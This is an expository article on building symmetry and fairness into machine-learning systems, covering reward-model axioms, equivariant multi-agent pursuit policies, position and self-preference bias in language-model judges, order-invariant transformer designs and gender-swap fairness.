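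A reward model can even contradict a *unanimous* preference. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved this for linear reward models, which score a response by a weighted sum of its features. Their example has six responses, but Hollender and Kraiczy note that four are enough. Suppose the responses have two features each:

- A = (2, 1)
- B = (1, 1)
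- C = (0, 0)
- D = (−0.01, 0.005)

Two thirds of raters rank four responses A, B, D, C, and the rest rank them D, C, B, A, so everyone prefers D to C. When every pair is compared equally often, the weights that minimise the loss are about 0.34 for the first feature and 0.2 for the second. C then scores 0 and D scores about −0.0024, so the model ranks C above D. This is because the same two weights have to fit all six pairs of responses. The large differences between the other pairs mostly determine the weights, and C and D are so similar that ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the loss.

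Ge and colleagues designed a rule that avoids both failures. It adapts the Copeland rule to fill the ranking one place at a time, and allows only rankings that a linear model can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. They present it as a theoretical benchmark and do not claim that it outperforms current training.

A more flexible reward model does not necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the model can still violate unanimous preferences when its score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or comes from a neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width and limited weights. Changing the data can help. If the comparisons cover all directions of difference between responses evenly, and the differences are all the same size, a linear model respects unanimity under suitable assumptions, though it may still violate majority preferences. In *Axiom Satisfiability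 of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) instead trained a linear model with a direct penalty for the unanimous and majority preferences it got wrong. On real data that recorded each annotator's choices, their model had 16% fewer violations than the standard one.

These theorems assume the features stay fixed, but developers of large language models often adjust them during training too. The results therefore show that a model trained with the standard loss can contradict its raters' preferences, but they don't establish how often deployed models do so.

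### A floor for everyone

Wojtowicz and colleagues also estimated how different training methods would affect 2,387 people who had compared language-model responses. Under pooled training, some people did worse than if the model had chosen between responses at random. The same was true when the researchers maximised total welfare, and when they gave every person an equal chance of deciding.

To protect these people, the researchers maximised total welfare while letting nobody's welfare fall below a chosen floor. They show that this is equivalent to giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it. Everyone gets the same guarantee, but providing it requires unequal weights. Average welfare fell as the researchers raised the floor, mainly because accommodating the preferences of a small number of people lowered everyone else's welfare.

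Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, doubt that anonymity is the right requirement for AI systems. A system that ignores everybody satisfies anonymity, and anonymity forbids giving more weight to the people a decision affects most. A designer could avoid the second problem by including the size of the effect in each person's input, as Koster and colleagues did with the players' coins. The system could then respond to what is at stake for each person while still ignoring their name.

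## Sharing captures in a simulated team of pursuers

Koster and colleagues built seat symmetry into their network and trained the rest. Designers can also use training to encourage symmetry, and Grupen, Selman and Lee (2022) tried both approaches on the same task in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies*. Three simulated pursuers chase an evader, and the aim is to prevent one pursuer from making nearly all the captures. Built-in symmetry equalised the captures, but slow teams then caught the evader less often. A training penalty kept the success rate higher but spread the captures less evenly.

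### How one pursuer became the capturer

At each step, every pursuer observes the positions and headings of everyone in the game, chooses a heading, and moves at its top speed. The evader follows a fixed formula rather than learning. The formula steers it away from the pursuers, most strongly from the nearest one. Its speed is always 1, so a pursuer with a speed above 1 can catch it alone, while slower pursuers have to work together.

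Each pursuer has a policy, the rule that turns its observations into a heading. A neural network computes the policy, and reinforcement learning adjusts the network to increase the reward. A capture added 50 points, and each step without a capture subtracted 0.1. In one version of the game, only the captor received the points for a capture. In the other, all three pursuers received the team's total.

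With shared reward, the team maintained its success rate even when the pursuers' speed was 0.5. With individual reward, success fell quickly once the pursuers were no faster than the evader. But shared reward does not specify who should do what. In the trained teams, two pursuers herded the evader towards the third, which made most of the captures. The pursuers started out identical and developed this division of labour during training.

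Individual reward did not prevent the problem either. At speeds between about 0.9 and 0.6, only one pursuer ever caught the evader. The other two never received a positive reward, drifted away from their earlier strategy of running straight at the evader, and became unable to catch it.

### Measuring fairness by who makes the capture

Grupen and colleagues call a team fair if there is no mutual information between reward and identity:

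I(R; Z) = H(R) − H(R | Z) = 0

Z is a pursuer's identity, and R records which pursuer made each capture. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Mutual information is how much learning Z reduces uncertainty about R. If it is zero, knowing the pursuers' identities does not help predict which one will make the capture.

The researchers calculated the score by comparing the entropy of the actual split of captures with that of an even split. For three pursuers, an even split has an entropy of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If pursuer A makes 80% of the captures and B and C make 10% each, the entropy is 0.92 bits, which is 0.66 bits less than for an even split. If A makes them all, the shortfall is 1.58 bits.

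This measure is based on who makes each capture, but under shared reward all three pursuers receive the same points whoever makes it. Calling it unfair that one pursuer usually makes the capture therefore assumes that making the capture matters in itself, as it might in a human team if whoever finished the job got the credit or took the greatest risk.

A team can also score well on this measure by failing. Suppose A makes every capture and failed chases count as one of the possible outcomes. The shortfall is 1.58 bits if the team always succeeds, 0.16 if it succeeds in one chase out of ten, and zero if it never succeeds. Grupen and colleagues acknowledge that a team whose members "share equitably in failure" scores as fair, so a good score means little without the capture rate.

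### Why identical policies equalise captures

Fairness through Equivariance, the hard version of Grupen and colleagues' method, gives every pursuer's network the same weights. They prove in three steps that this makes the team fair. Let s be the state of the game and σ a relabelling of the pursuers.

1. *The team's policy is equivariant.* All the pursuers follow the same policy, so if A and B swap positions, they also swap actions. In symbols, π(σs) = σπ(s).
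2. *Relabelled chases are equally likely.* The proof assumes that the pursuers are identical in speed and in everything else that affects their performance. It also assumes that their starting positions are exchangeable, so A starting on the left and B on the right is as likely as the reverse. Any complete chase is then as likely as the same chase with A and B exchanged.
3. *Captures are equally likely.* Every chase in which A makes the capture has an equally likely counterpart in which B does. Identity therefore gives no information about reward, and I(R; Z) = 0.

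Even with identical policies, pursuer A could make most of the captures if it were faster or always started closest to the evader. The result also concerns averages, so one pursuer can still make the capture in any given chase.

Besides equal weights, the first step requires each network to receive its own pursuer's position separately and to ignore the order of the other two. If three identical networks read the same list of positions in the same order, they produce the same heading, and the pursuers move in parallel wherever they are. A weaker condition would still equalise captures. Suppose A's network reads B's position before C's, B's reads C's before A's, and C's reads A's before B's. The team is then equivariant only under rotations of the three pursuers, but these can put any pursuer in any other's place, as in the equitable voting rules.

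### Replacing the guarantee with a penalty

The soft version, Fairness through Equivariance Regularization, lets each pursuer keep its own weights. During training, it penalises pursuer i for differing from each teammate j by

1 − cos(πᵢ(s) − πⱼ(s))

averaged over teammates and states. The penalty is 0 when two headings match, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite. The researchers used a cosine because headings wrap around, so that 359° and 1° are only 2° apart.

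A weight, λ, sets how much the penalty counts relative to the reward. With λ = 0 the pursuers train without any constraint, and larger values push their policies closer together.

This formula measures departures from equivariance only if s describes the game from a single pursuer's viewpoint, so that it compares what A and B would each do in the same place. Read literally, it can penalize symmetric behaviour. Suppose A and B are on opposite sides of the evader and both run straight at it. Their behaviour is symmetric because they would swap headings if they swapped places. But their headings are opposite, so the penalty is 2, its maximum.

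### The cost at different speeds

Grupen and colleagues trained teams of three for 125,000 episodes, lowering the pursuers' speed from 1.2 to 0.4 during that time. They then tested the teams at fixed speeds, in 100 chases for each of five random seeds.

The team with the hard constraint shared captures far more evenly than the unconstrained team, as expected from the proof. But below a speed of 0.9, its success rate fell steeply, much faster than the unconstrained team's.

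The soft version reduced success little or not at all at speeds of about 0.8 and above. With λ between 0.1 and 0.5, success did not drop until the speed fell to about 0.7, though captures were slightly less even. Heavier penalties removed this advantage. At λ = 0.9 the team did about as well as under the hard constraint or worse, and at λ = 1 it did worse during training. If the penalty did compare the pursuers' actual headings, this would be unsurprising, because a team that has to run in one direction cannot surround its target.

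Grupen and colleagues conclude that fairness barely reduces a team's performance when the task is easy but reduces it substantially as the task gets harder. Grupen (2023) reaches the same conclusion from the same experiments in a doctoral thesis, *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*. The pattern is plausible, since only fast pursuers can catch the evader without dividing up the work, but the evidence comes from a single game with teams of three.

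The fairness scores at low speeds are harder to interpret. Below a speed of 0.9, the unconstrained team also scored as relatively even, which the researchers attribute to its failures. That explanation fits poorly with their finding that teams trained on shared reward maintained their success rate down to a speed of 0.5.

### Did symmetry cause the loss?

Grupen and colleagues attribute the loss to role assignment, arguing that the hard constraint forces πᵢ(s) = πⱼ(s), while a division of labour requires the two to differ. But equivariance does not require equal actions. For example, a policy could assign roles by position, so that the pursuer closest to the evader chases it while the other two cut off its escape. This policy is equivariant because pursuers who swap places also swap roles. Symmetry would force two pursuers to act alike only if nothing distinguished their situations, which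 almost never happens when they start at random positions.

The researchers' own comparison strategy, in which pursuers run straight at the evader, illustrates this. They correctly classed it as equivariant, although pursuers in different places move in different directions.

Under the assumptions of the fairness proof, group averaging could even equalise captures without reducing the team's performance, just as it made auctions symmetric without reducing their performance when the bidders were alike. Suppose an unconstrained team succeeds in 90% of chases and one pursuer makes 80% of the captures. If the pursuers draw lots before each chase to decide who runs which of the three trained policies, the team still succeeds in 90% of chases, but each pursuer makes a third of the captures on average.

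This method requires each pursuer to keep its role until the chase ends, but a shared policy that receives only the current positions has no record of the draw. Grupen and colleagues therefore measured the loss from one way of imposing symmetry and from the difficulty of training it, rather than the loss from symmetry itself.

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Pursuit using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (de Souza, Newbury and colleagues, 2020) reports an earlier experiment that supports this view. All three pursuers were trained to use the same policy, and each pursuer's network listed its teammates by their angle from its heading, not by name. The team caught the evader in every trial, even when the evader was twice as fast as the pursuers, which corresponds to a pursuer speed of 0.5 in the other study. The pursuers often split into two groups, pushed the evader against a wall and blocked its escape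 on both sides.

De Souza and colleagues also used a walled arena and rewarded pursuers for spreading out around the evader, whereas Grupen describes a space that wraps around at the edges. Because of these differences, the comparison cannot show how much the hard constraint reduced performance in the original game, but it does show that slow pursuers with identical policies can divide up the work.

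### When agents have nothing to tell them apart

Symmetry has a real cost when agents must act differently but are in identical situations. Tessera, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *HyperMARL*, study a game in which two agents each choose between two options. Each earns 1 if their choices differ and 0.5 if they match. If both follow the same policy and pick the first option with probability α, each earns on average

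0.75 − (α − 0.5)²

They can therefore average at most 0.75, which they reach by choosing at random. Two agents with separate policies can earn 1 every time.

The researchers also trained larger teams, with as many options as agents. An agent alone on its option earned 1, and k agents on the same option earned 1/k each. The game lasted ten rounds, and before each choice every agent saw the whole team's previous choices. The table shows the average rewards after training. The last column gives the calculated average if every agent chose at random, which is the most identical agents can earn when nothing distinguishes them.

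| Agents | Separate networks | Shared policy | Shared policy with name labels | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.64 |

The shared policies earned as much as a team gets when everyone picks the same option. Choosing at random would also have been symmetric and would have earned far more, matching the separate networks in a team of 16. Most of the shared policies' shortfall therefore came from training.

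The remaining loss would be smaller if two agents could also remember which of the previous choices was their own. They could choose at random until their choices differed and then repeat them. Both would follow the same policy, and they would average 0.95 over ten rounds.

Symmetry helps when agents should all do the same thing. In a second game, which rewarded matching choices, the shared policies earned the maximum of 1 at every team size, while 16 separate networks averaged 0.07. Symmetry between options can also help. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) gives an example in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and are rewarded only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Players who treat the nine identical levers alike both choose the tenth and earn 0.9, whereas strangers who each pick one of the nine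 at random would average 0.11.

### Later teams with shared policies and different roles

A common remedy is to add a name label to each agent's observations. *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this so agents can take on different roles while sharing weights. As the table shows, the labels helped only partly. Tessera and colleagues found that when agents had similar observations but needed different actions, training one tended to undo what another had learned.

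Their own system, HyperMARL, uses a second network to turn each agent's label into a separate set of weights. In a task where four agents had to collect different pieces of food, it performed as well as fully separate networks. An ordinary shared network did worse, even when the researchers gave it the same number of adjustable weights. Kim, Oh and Kim (2026), in *Prism*, give each agent its own mask over shared weights and report competitive performance with less computation.

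These methods can recover the lost performance because they let the network treat agents differently based on their identities. The fairness proof then no longer applies, and nothing in the design would prevent one pursuer from making most of the captures again.

*Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Büchi, Flageat and colleagues, 2026) ties roles to events instead. The agents share one policy. When something important changes, such as a door opening, a second network takes in every agent's observations and produces a small adjustment to the policy for each agent. The agents keep these adjustments until the next event, which gives them the memory that a fixed role requires.

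This system completed at least 95% of attempts on each of four standard tasks. On a simulated football task, plain weight sharing and three other methods almost never succeeded. In another task, one agent had to hold down a plate to keep a door open while its teammates passed through, then follow once a teammate had pressed a second plate on the far side. Only the event-based system solved this task. When the researchers assigned roles only once, at the start, the last agent remained stuck behind the door.

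How the event-based system compares with HyperMARL may depend on the set-up. HyperMARL did badly on Büchi and colleagues' version of the food-collecting task, although it had matched separate networks in its own developers' tests. The event-based system requires designers to list the relevant events in advance, and its central network needs access to every agent's observations.

Other recent results suggest that the main problem with shared policies is that they are hard to train, though researchers disagree about why. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) compares shared and separate policies for two language-model agents, one that searches for information and one that writes the answer. The shared policy was slightly better early in training, but the separate ones overtook it, which the paper attributes to less interference between the two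 jobs. *Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) studies tasks whose successive phases need different behaviour. There too, a single policy fell behind as the number of phases grew, and making it larger did not help. However, the paper's tests indicated that interference was not the main cause.

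## Language models that judge options in any order

Suppose the hostel asks a language model to choose between Ruth's and Omar's applications. One application has to come first in the prompt. The same person should win in either order, so if the model answers "first" or "second", its answer should change when the hostel swaps the applications. Companies and researchers now use language models to compare job applicants, summaries and other models' answers, and swapping the order often changes the winner.

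### How often the order changes the verdict

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 recent science articles from the *Guardian*. Four judge models then compared each pair of summaries in both orders. A judge that picks the first summary both times has chosen two different summaries, so at least one of its verdicts is wrong. When the judges had to choose a winner, the share of pairs for which a judge's choice changed with the order ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

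DeepSeek-V3.1 reversed itself 53% of the time, about as often as a judge that tossed a coin would, but nearly all its reversals went the same way, so indecision alone doesn't explain them. When the article came before the summaries, the model picked whichever summary came first in both orders about 52 times as often as it picked whichever came second in both. When the article came last, it tended to pick the second summary instead. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article.

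Language models that compare résumés can favour the one shown second. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) reports that all four models it audited chose the stronger of two résumés significantly more often when it came second. Two of them chose it less than half the time when it came first. Some prompts in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) tell the model not to favour the first candidate, which is the opposite of the bias reported for these four models.

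The size of the bias varies widely between judges. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second summary in both orders for 794 pairs and the first in both orders for only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so for 68 and 38 pairs, respectively. The eight judges in *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compared chatbot replies containing advertisements, gave inconsistent verdicts 31% of the time on average, and the best judge 24%. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, reversed its verdict on 79% of pairs in one set of long texts from *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026).

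Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine providers. They measured position bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of wins that went to the first answer. On a standard set of chatbot answers, it ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. To see what these numbers imply, let F be the share of pairs in which a judge picks the first answer both times, and S the share in which it picks the second both times. If there are no ties, the first position wins F + (1 − F − S)/2 of the verdicts, so

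position bias = |F − S| / 2

A bias of 0.192 therefore means that at least 38% of pairs were reversed. Pairs can also be reversed when the bias is near zero, because F and S could both be 15%. Repeating a question in the same order would not reveal these reversals, since two of the judges had a position bias above 0.1 even though their test–retest reliability was above 0.95.

The order should matter most when the options are nearly equal. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) used texts that teachers had compared for ease of reading, and found most of the position bias in pairs that were close in difficulty. Zarei and colleagues found that pairs whose verdicts changed with the order were barely more alike in wording or structure than the others. However, nearly all their pairs were very similar, and two summaries can resemble each other but differ in quality. If close pairs are the main problem,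 a clearly unsuitable applicant gains little from a good position, but the order may decide between two strong applicants.

### Why a transformer sees the order

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one by a list of numbers. In each layer, a step called attention updates token i by adding up information from other tokens:

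new information for token i = Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here vⱼ is the information from token j, αᵢⱼ is the weight it gets, and Mᵢⱼ is 1 if token i can use token j and 0 if not. As in *Deep Sets*, the sum ignores order, so attention alone could not distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Language models need information about word order, and they get it in two ways.

Position codes mark where each token stands in the text. The causal mask sets Mᵢⱼ to 0 whenever token j comes after token i, so each token can use only itself and earlier ones. If Ruth's application comes first, the model can use hers when processing Omar's, but not the reverse. *Permutation-Robust Decision Modeling with Candidate-Independent Block-Causal Attention* (2026) points out that reordering the candidates changes both their positions and which tokens each can use, although the decision to be made is the same.

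Removing only one of these sources does not help. Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026), in *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested LLaVA, a model that reads images and text, on 75 four-option questions in all 24 orders. It gave the same answer in every order for 49% of the questions. That figure was 20% when they only tied the position codes to the content of the options, 27% when they only changed the mask, and 96% when they did both.

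One way to judge options in any order is to put them into a standard order first. Alur, Hays and colleagues (2025), in *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models*, prove that a simplified transformer with a causal mask cannot undo a reordering in place, however many layers it has. Undoing any reordering means moving at least one item to an earlier position, and the mask blocks information from moving in that direction. Two layers are enough if the designer removes the mask or adds blank "scratch" tokens after the list, where they can receive information from everything before them.

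### Building the order out

*Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues, 2024) introduced Set-Based Prompting, which changes a trained model's position codes and attention mask without retraining it. If the instructions occupy positions 1 to 20, Ruth's and Omar's applications both start at position 21, and the closing question starts after the end of the longer one. The tokens in each application can use the instructions and earlier tokens in the same application, but nothing in the other application, while the tokens in the closing question can use everything before them.

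At each layer, the numbers the model computes for Ruth's application depend only on the instructions and her own text, so they are the same wherever her application appears in the prompt. At the closing question, the model adds up information from the same tokens in either order, so its answer is the same too.

On one set of common-sense questions, accuracy with Set-Based Prompting usually fell between the share of questions the unmodified model got right in both of two orders and the share it got right in at least one. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, accuracy fell below that range. On a broader exam, McIlroy-Young and colleagues tried all 24 orders of the answer options. Set-Based Prompting did at least as well as a typical order for the Llama 2 models, but about as badly as the worst order for Llama 3. They suggest three possible reasons for lost accuracy: the model does less computation, it processes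 each option without information from the others, and it was not trained on such inputs.

Egressy and Stühmer (2025), in *Set-LLM*, retrained models to work with a similar structure. They made four changes:

1. They removed the ordinary position codes.
2. They removed the causal mask from the prompt, so every token there could use every other.
3. They added position codes that number the tokens of every option from the same starting point.
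4. They added a mask that stops the tokens of one option from using those of another.

The fourth change, a new mask, ties each description to the right person. Suppose one prompt contains "Ruth is housed" and "Omar is homeless", and another contains "Ruth is homeless" and "Omar is housed". With only the first three changes, the model cannot tell these prompts apart, because both have the same words at the same position numbers and every word can use every other.

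The table shows how each change affected Gemma 2B, a small Google model that Egressy and Stühmer trained and tested on school science questions. The last column counts a question only if the model answered it correctly in every order.

| Version | Average accuracy | Correct in every order |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 55.2% | 23.7% |
| Change 1 | 35.7% | 14.8% |
| Changes 1 and 2 | 32.1% | 32.1% |
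| Changes 1 to 3 | 51.3% | 51.3% |
| All four changes | 57.8% | 57.8% |
| All four, with extra general training | 65.0% | 65.0% |

Without position codes, the model's answers still depended on the order of the options because of the causal mask. Removing the mask made the answers consistent but hid the order of words within each sentence from the model. The last two changes recovered the lost accuracy. With the same extra training, the ordinary model averaged 56.3% accuracy, or about 60% when its answer was chosen by a vote across all the orders.

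Across five models and four sets of questions, Set-LLM beat the ordinary model's average accuracy in 18 of 20 comparisons and beat voting in 16. Egressy and Stühmer conclude that no trade-off is necessary. Their evidence supports this for multiple-choice questions and models with up to 8 billion parameters, but they did not test Set-LLM on long applications or essays.

Cheng and colleagues extended shared positions to three models that read images as well as text. They tested the models by reordering answers, images and worked examples, and by swapping an image with the question about it. Averaged over eight tests per model, shared positions raised the percentage of questions answered correctly in every order from 53.3% to 62.5% without retraining, while average accuracy stayed at 63.3%. They then trained the modified models to reproduce the original models' answers to about 1,600 questions,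 each in its original order. That raised average accuracy to 66.2% and the percentage answered correctly in every order to 65.6%.

### Rounding errors and missing comparisons

The guarantees assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice and gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Reordering the options can change the order of such additions inside a model, and the small differences build up over many layers.

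Cheng and colleagues' modified LLaVA gave the same answer in every order for 93% of the 75 questions with ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, and for all of them with 32-bit arithmetic. Egressy and Stühmer also needed 32 bits. Cheng and colleagues reached 100% with 16 bits by always doing the additions in an order set by the content of the options. Neither fix helped the original model, because its order dependence came from its structure.

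A more serious drawback is that the model cannot compare isolated options until it reaches the text after them. Yoon, Ahn and colleagues (2025) argue in *RoToR* that this loses more information as the number of options grows. When Cheng and colleagues separated an image from a question about it, average accuracy fell by 7 to 23 percentage points. But symmetry requires only that the mask treat the parts alike, not that it isolate them. When Cheng and colleagues let the image and the question each use information from the other, accuracy rose in five of six comparisons, in one case from 56% to 80%.

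*LightDecision-1* (2026) and *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) first process each option separately, then compare the results using attention without position codes. This makes them equivariant, like the auction networks, but exact ties still need a tie-breaker. *DeciForm* (2026) breaks ties by the content of the options. This method cannot separate two identical options, just as no symmetric voting rule could separate Ruth and Omar when their votes were tied.

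Sometimes the order of the options carries meaning. Yoon and colleagues give the example of "none of the above", which has to come last. They run both an ordinary and an order-invariant model and take the more confident answer, with a small bonus for the ordinary model. The combined system can handle questions where order matters and questions where it doesn't, but it is no longer guaranteed to give the same answer when the options are reordered. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that numbering the options improved accuracy but also removed this guarantee, since the label "option 1" shows which option came first.

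Another exact method is to sort the options, for instance alphabetically, before the model reads them. Every ordering of the same options then produces the same prompt, and the model only has to run once. But like an alphabetical tie-break, this can favour some names over others. If the model tends to prefer the second application, Ruth will benefit every time she competes with Omar.

### Asking in every order

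Anyone who cannot change a model's internals can still run it on both orders of a pair. A common precaution, used in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), is to count a win only if the two verdicts agree. Another is to average the probabilities from the two runs, which is group averaging. Suppose the model gives Ruth a 70% chance of being the better applicant when she comes first and 40% when she comes second. Her average is 55%, so she wins under averaging, but requiring agreement produces a tie because the two verdicts differ.

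With K options, the cost depends on how many orders the user tries:

| Options | Symmetry built in | Every rotation (K) | Every pair, both ways (K(K − 1)) | Every order (K!) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 run | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 run | 4 | 12 | 24 |
| 10 | 1 run | 10 | 90 | 3,628,800 |

When a model judges all the options in a single question, only averaging over every order guarantees full symmetry. Rotations put each applicant in each position once, but they never turn Ruth, Omar, Leila into Ruth, Leila, Omar, so the result could still depend on which of those orders the rotations start from. Comparing every pair in both orders also treats all applicants alike, but it can produce a cycle like Condorcet's. Zarei and colleagues found cycles in at most 1.7% of the triples of summaries where the judge was consistent on all three pairs. Under the worst conditions, though, the judge was that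 consistent on fewer than a fifth of triples.

Averaging can also make a model more accurate. In *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing*, Liusie, Fathullah and Gales (2024) raised a Llama 2 model's accuracy on reading questions from 61.2% to 68.3% by averaging over all 24 orders of the options. They also used distillation, training smaller models to reproduce such averages from a single order, so that the many runs were needed only during training.

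The distilled model that judged which of two summaries was more coherent had about a thirtieth as many parameters as the original. It was right 65.1% of the time, compared with 61.6% for one run of the original and 68.9% for the original's average. Its sensitivity to order, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.04, compared with 0.42 for the original. On the harder reading questions, the distilled model was right only 47.9% of the time. When Liusie and colleagues also gave it one answer from the original model, its accuracy rose to 68.1%, but its sensitivity to order was 0.25.

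Developers can also reward consistency directly. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes training that rewards a judge for reaching the right verdict and for reaching the same verdict in both orders. Like training voting networks on relabelled elections, this does not guarantee symmetry on new cases. Liusie and colleagues saw a related failure in FlanT5-11B, whose earlier training had included exam questions. Its sensitivity was 0.10 on reading questions but about 0.4 when it compared summaries.

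Letting the judge declare a tie takes less computation. Zarei and colleagues offered an "Equal" option and asked the judges to assess each criterion before deciding. Together, these changes reduced inconsistent outcomes, including ties declared in only one order, by 44% to 65%. A hostel with one free place would still need a way to break ties.

### Does scale make built-in symmetry unnecessary?

Some researchers expect larger models and more data to make special symmetric designs unnecessary. A prominent example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold 2 had a component with rotational symmetry built in. AlphaFold 3, described in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson et al., 2024), replaced it with a component that had no such guarantee, and the developers trained the new system on randomly rotated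 molecules instead. AlphaFold 3 was more accurate and handled more kinds of molecule. But the developers also changed much else, so its success shows that built-in rotational symmetry was not necessary, not that removing it helped.

Brehmer and colleagues tested this more directly in *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (2025). They trained ordinary and equivariant transformers to predict how solid objects move and collide. The equivariant models learned more from limited data, though the ordinary ones could catch up by training for long enough on rotated copies of the data. The equivariant models also did better at every amount of computation tested. A developer with little data could therefore use augmentation instead of building in the symmetry, but building it in would still help if computing power were limited.

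In *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, Wang (2026) trained models to predict movement using only a limited range of orientations. In the two- and three-dimensional tests, an ordinary network's errors were typically 13 to 17 times larger at unfamiliar orientations than at familiar ones, while the equivariant network's errors stayed the same. Training the ordinary network on rotated examples from the whole range reduced this ratio to between 1.06 and 1.46 but did not eliminate the gap. The equivariant network had no advantage at familiar orientations, and its errors there were only moderate. Wang ran these experiments on a laptop, so they provide little evidence about very large models.

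Training could in principle produce the same structure that designers build in. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a network as a whole is exactly equivariant, then each of its layers is too, apart from inactive parts. The proof assumes that different settings of the weights compute the same function only when they are related in certain simple ways, which mathematicians have proved for some kinds of network but not others. The theorem does not show that training ever reaches exact symmetry.

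The evidence is mixed on whether larger language models show less position bias as judges. Norman and colleagues found less of it in frontier and reasoning models overall, and Claude Opus 4.6 had a bias of 0.004. But GPT-5.4's bias was 0.083, much higher than the 0.013 of the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. A bias of 0.083 means one position wins 58% of the time and the other 42%. Those tests were in spring 2026, and some of the stronger models released since may do better. Alur and colleagues' result suggests that extra layers alone may not be enough. Their scratch tokens offer one reason why models that write out their reasoning might be less affected by reordering.

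The protein example is also an imperfect guide to judging. A small error that depends on a protein's orientation makes its predicted shape slightly worse, but a small preference for one position can decide which of two similar applicants gets a job, and anyone who controls the order can exploit it. For two options, exact symmetry takes only one extra run, so there is little reason to rely on scale. Built-in symmetry would save much more computation on long lists, but Egressy and Stühmer, and Cheng and colleagues, tested it only on models far smaller than the leading ones.

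### Judges that prefer their own writing

A judge can ignore the order of the options and still be unfair, for instance by always choosing the longer application. Zarei and colleagues found that the longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons before they controlled for length, and 57% after they made the writers keep each summary close to a tenth of the article's length. Order symmetry also doesn't stop a judge from treating applicants differently by race or sex.

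Self-preference is a similar problem. If a language model helped Omar write his application and the same model judges it, the model may favour the style it would have used. Averaging over both orders doesn't remove this advantage, because the application has the same style in either position. In "How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?" (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested recent models on tasks from its own work and found that the models preferred their own output to better human work.

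Researchers need an independent standard to detect self-preference, since a model that often picks its own text may have written the better one. Epoch AI used its own staff's standard for the work. Zarei and colleagues compared GPT-OSS-120b's verdicts on its own summaries with those of the other judges, and found no self-preference overall. The two findings are compatible, because the tasks were very different and Zarei and colleagues tested only one model as both writer and judge. Their comparison could also miss a preference that all the judges shared, such as one for machine-written prose.

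One way to avoid the problem is to compare only texts by the same model, as *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* did with two sets of answers from GPT-5.1, but this is impossible when the aim is to compare different writers. Another is to let two models judge each other's work and average their verdicts. Suppose models X and Y write equally well. If each picks its own text 60% of the time, each wins half the verdicts on average. But if X still picks its own text 60% of the time and Y picks each text half the time, X wins 55%. Averaging therefore favours the model with the stronger preference for its own writing, even though the procedure treats both models alike.

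## Language models that treat demographic groups alike

A language model can give the same result whichever of two applications comes first and still write about Ruth and Omar differently because one is a woman and the other a man. A designer who wants to build in equal treatment must first define what it means to swap one group for another. This is harder than swapping two applications, which are separate blocks of text, because a person's sex or race can affect words anywhere in a text.

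### Fairness as a swap of words

Basu, Sattigeri and colleagues (2022), in *Equi-Tuning*, defined the swap with lists of paired words, such as "man" and "woman", "he" and "she", and "king" and "queen". Every other word counts as neutral. The swap, g, replaces each listed word with its partner and leaves neutral words alone, so "he is playing chess" becomes "she is playing chess". If X₁ is a prompt and X₂ a reply, the model is fair when

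P(gX₂ | gX₁) = P(X₂ | X₁)

In other words, swapping the gendered words in a prompt must swap the probabilities of the corresponding replies. "Dad" must be as likely after "he is a" as "mom" is after "she is a". A neutral word such as "doctor" must be equally likely after both prompts. If the prompt contains only neutral words, as in "the doctor said that", "he" and "she" must be equally likely to come next.

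Group averaging gives any language model this property. A model writes one word or part of a word at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next word. The table shows invented probabilities for a model with only four words to choose from.

| Next word | Original, "he is a" | Original, "she is a" | Averaged, "he is a" | Averaged, "she is a" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | 50% | 20% | 35% | 35% |
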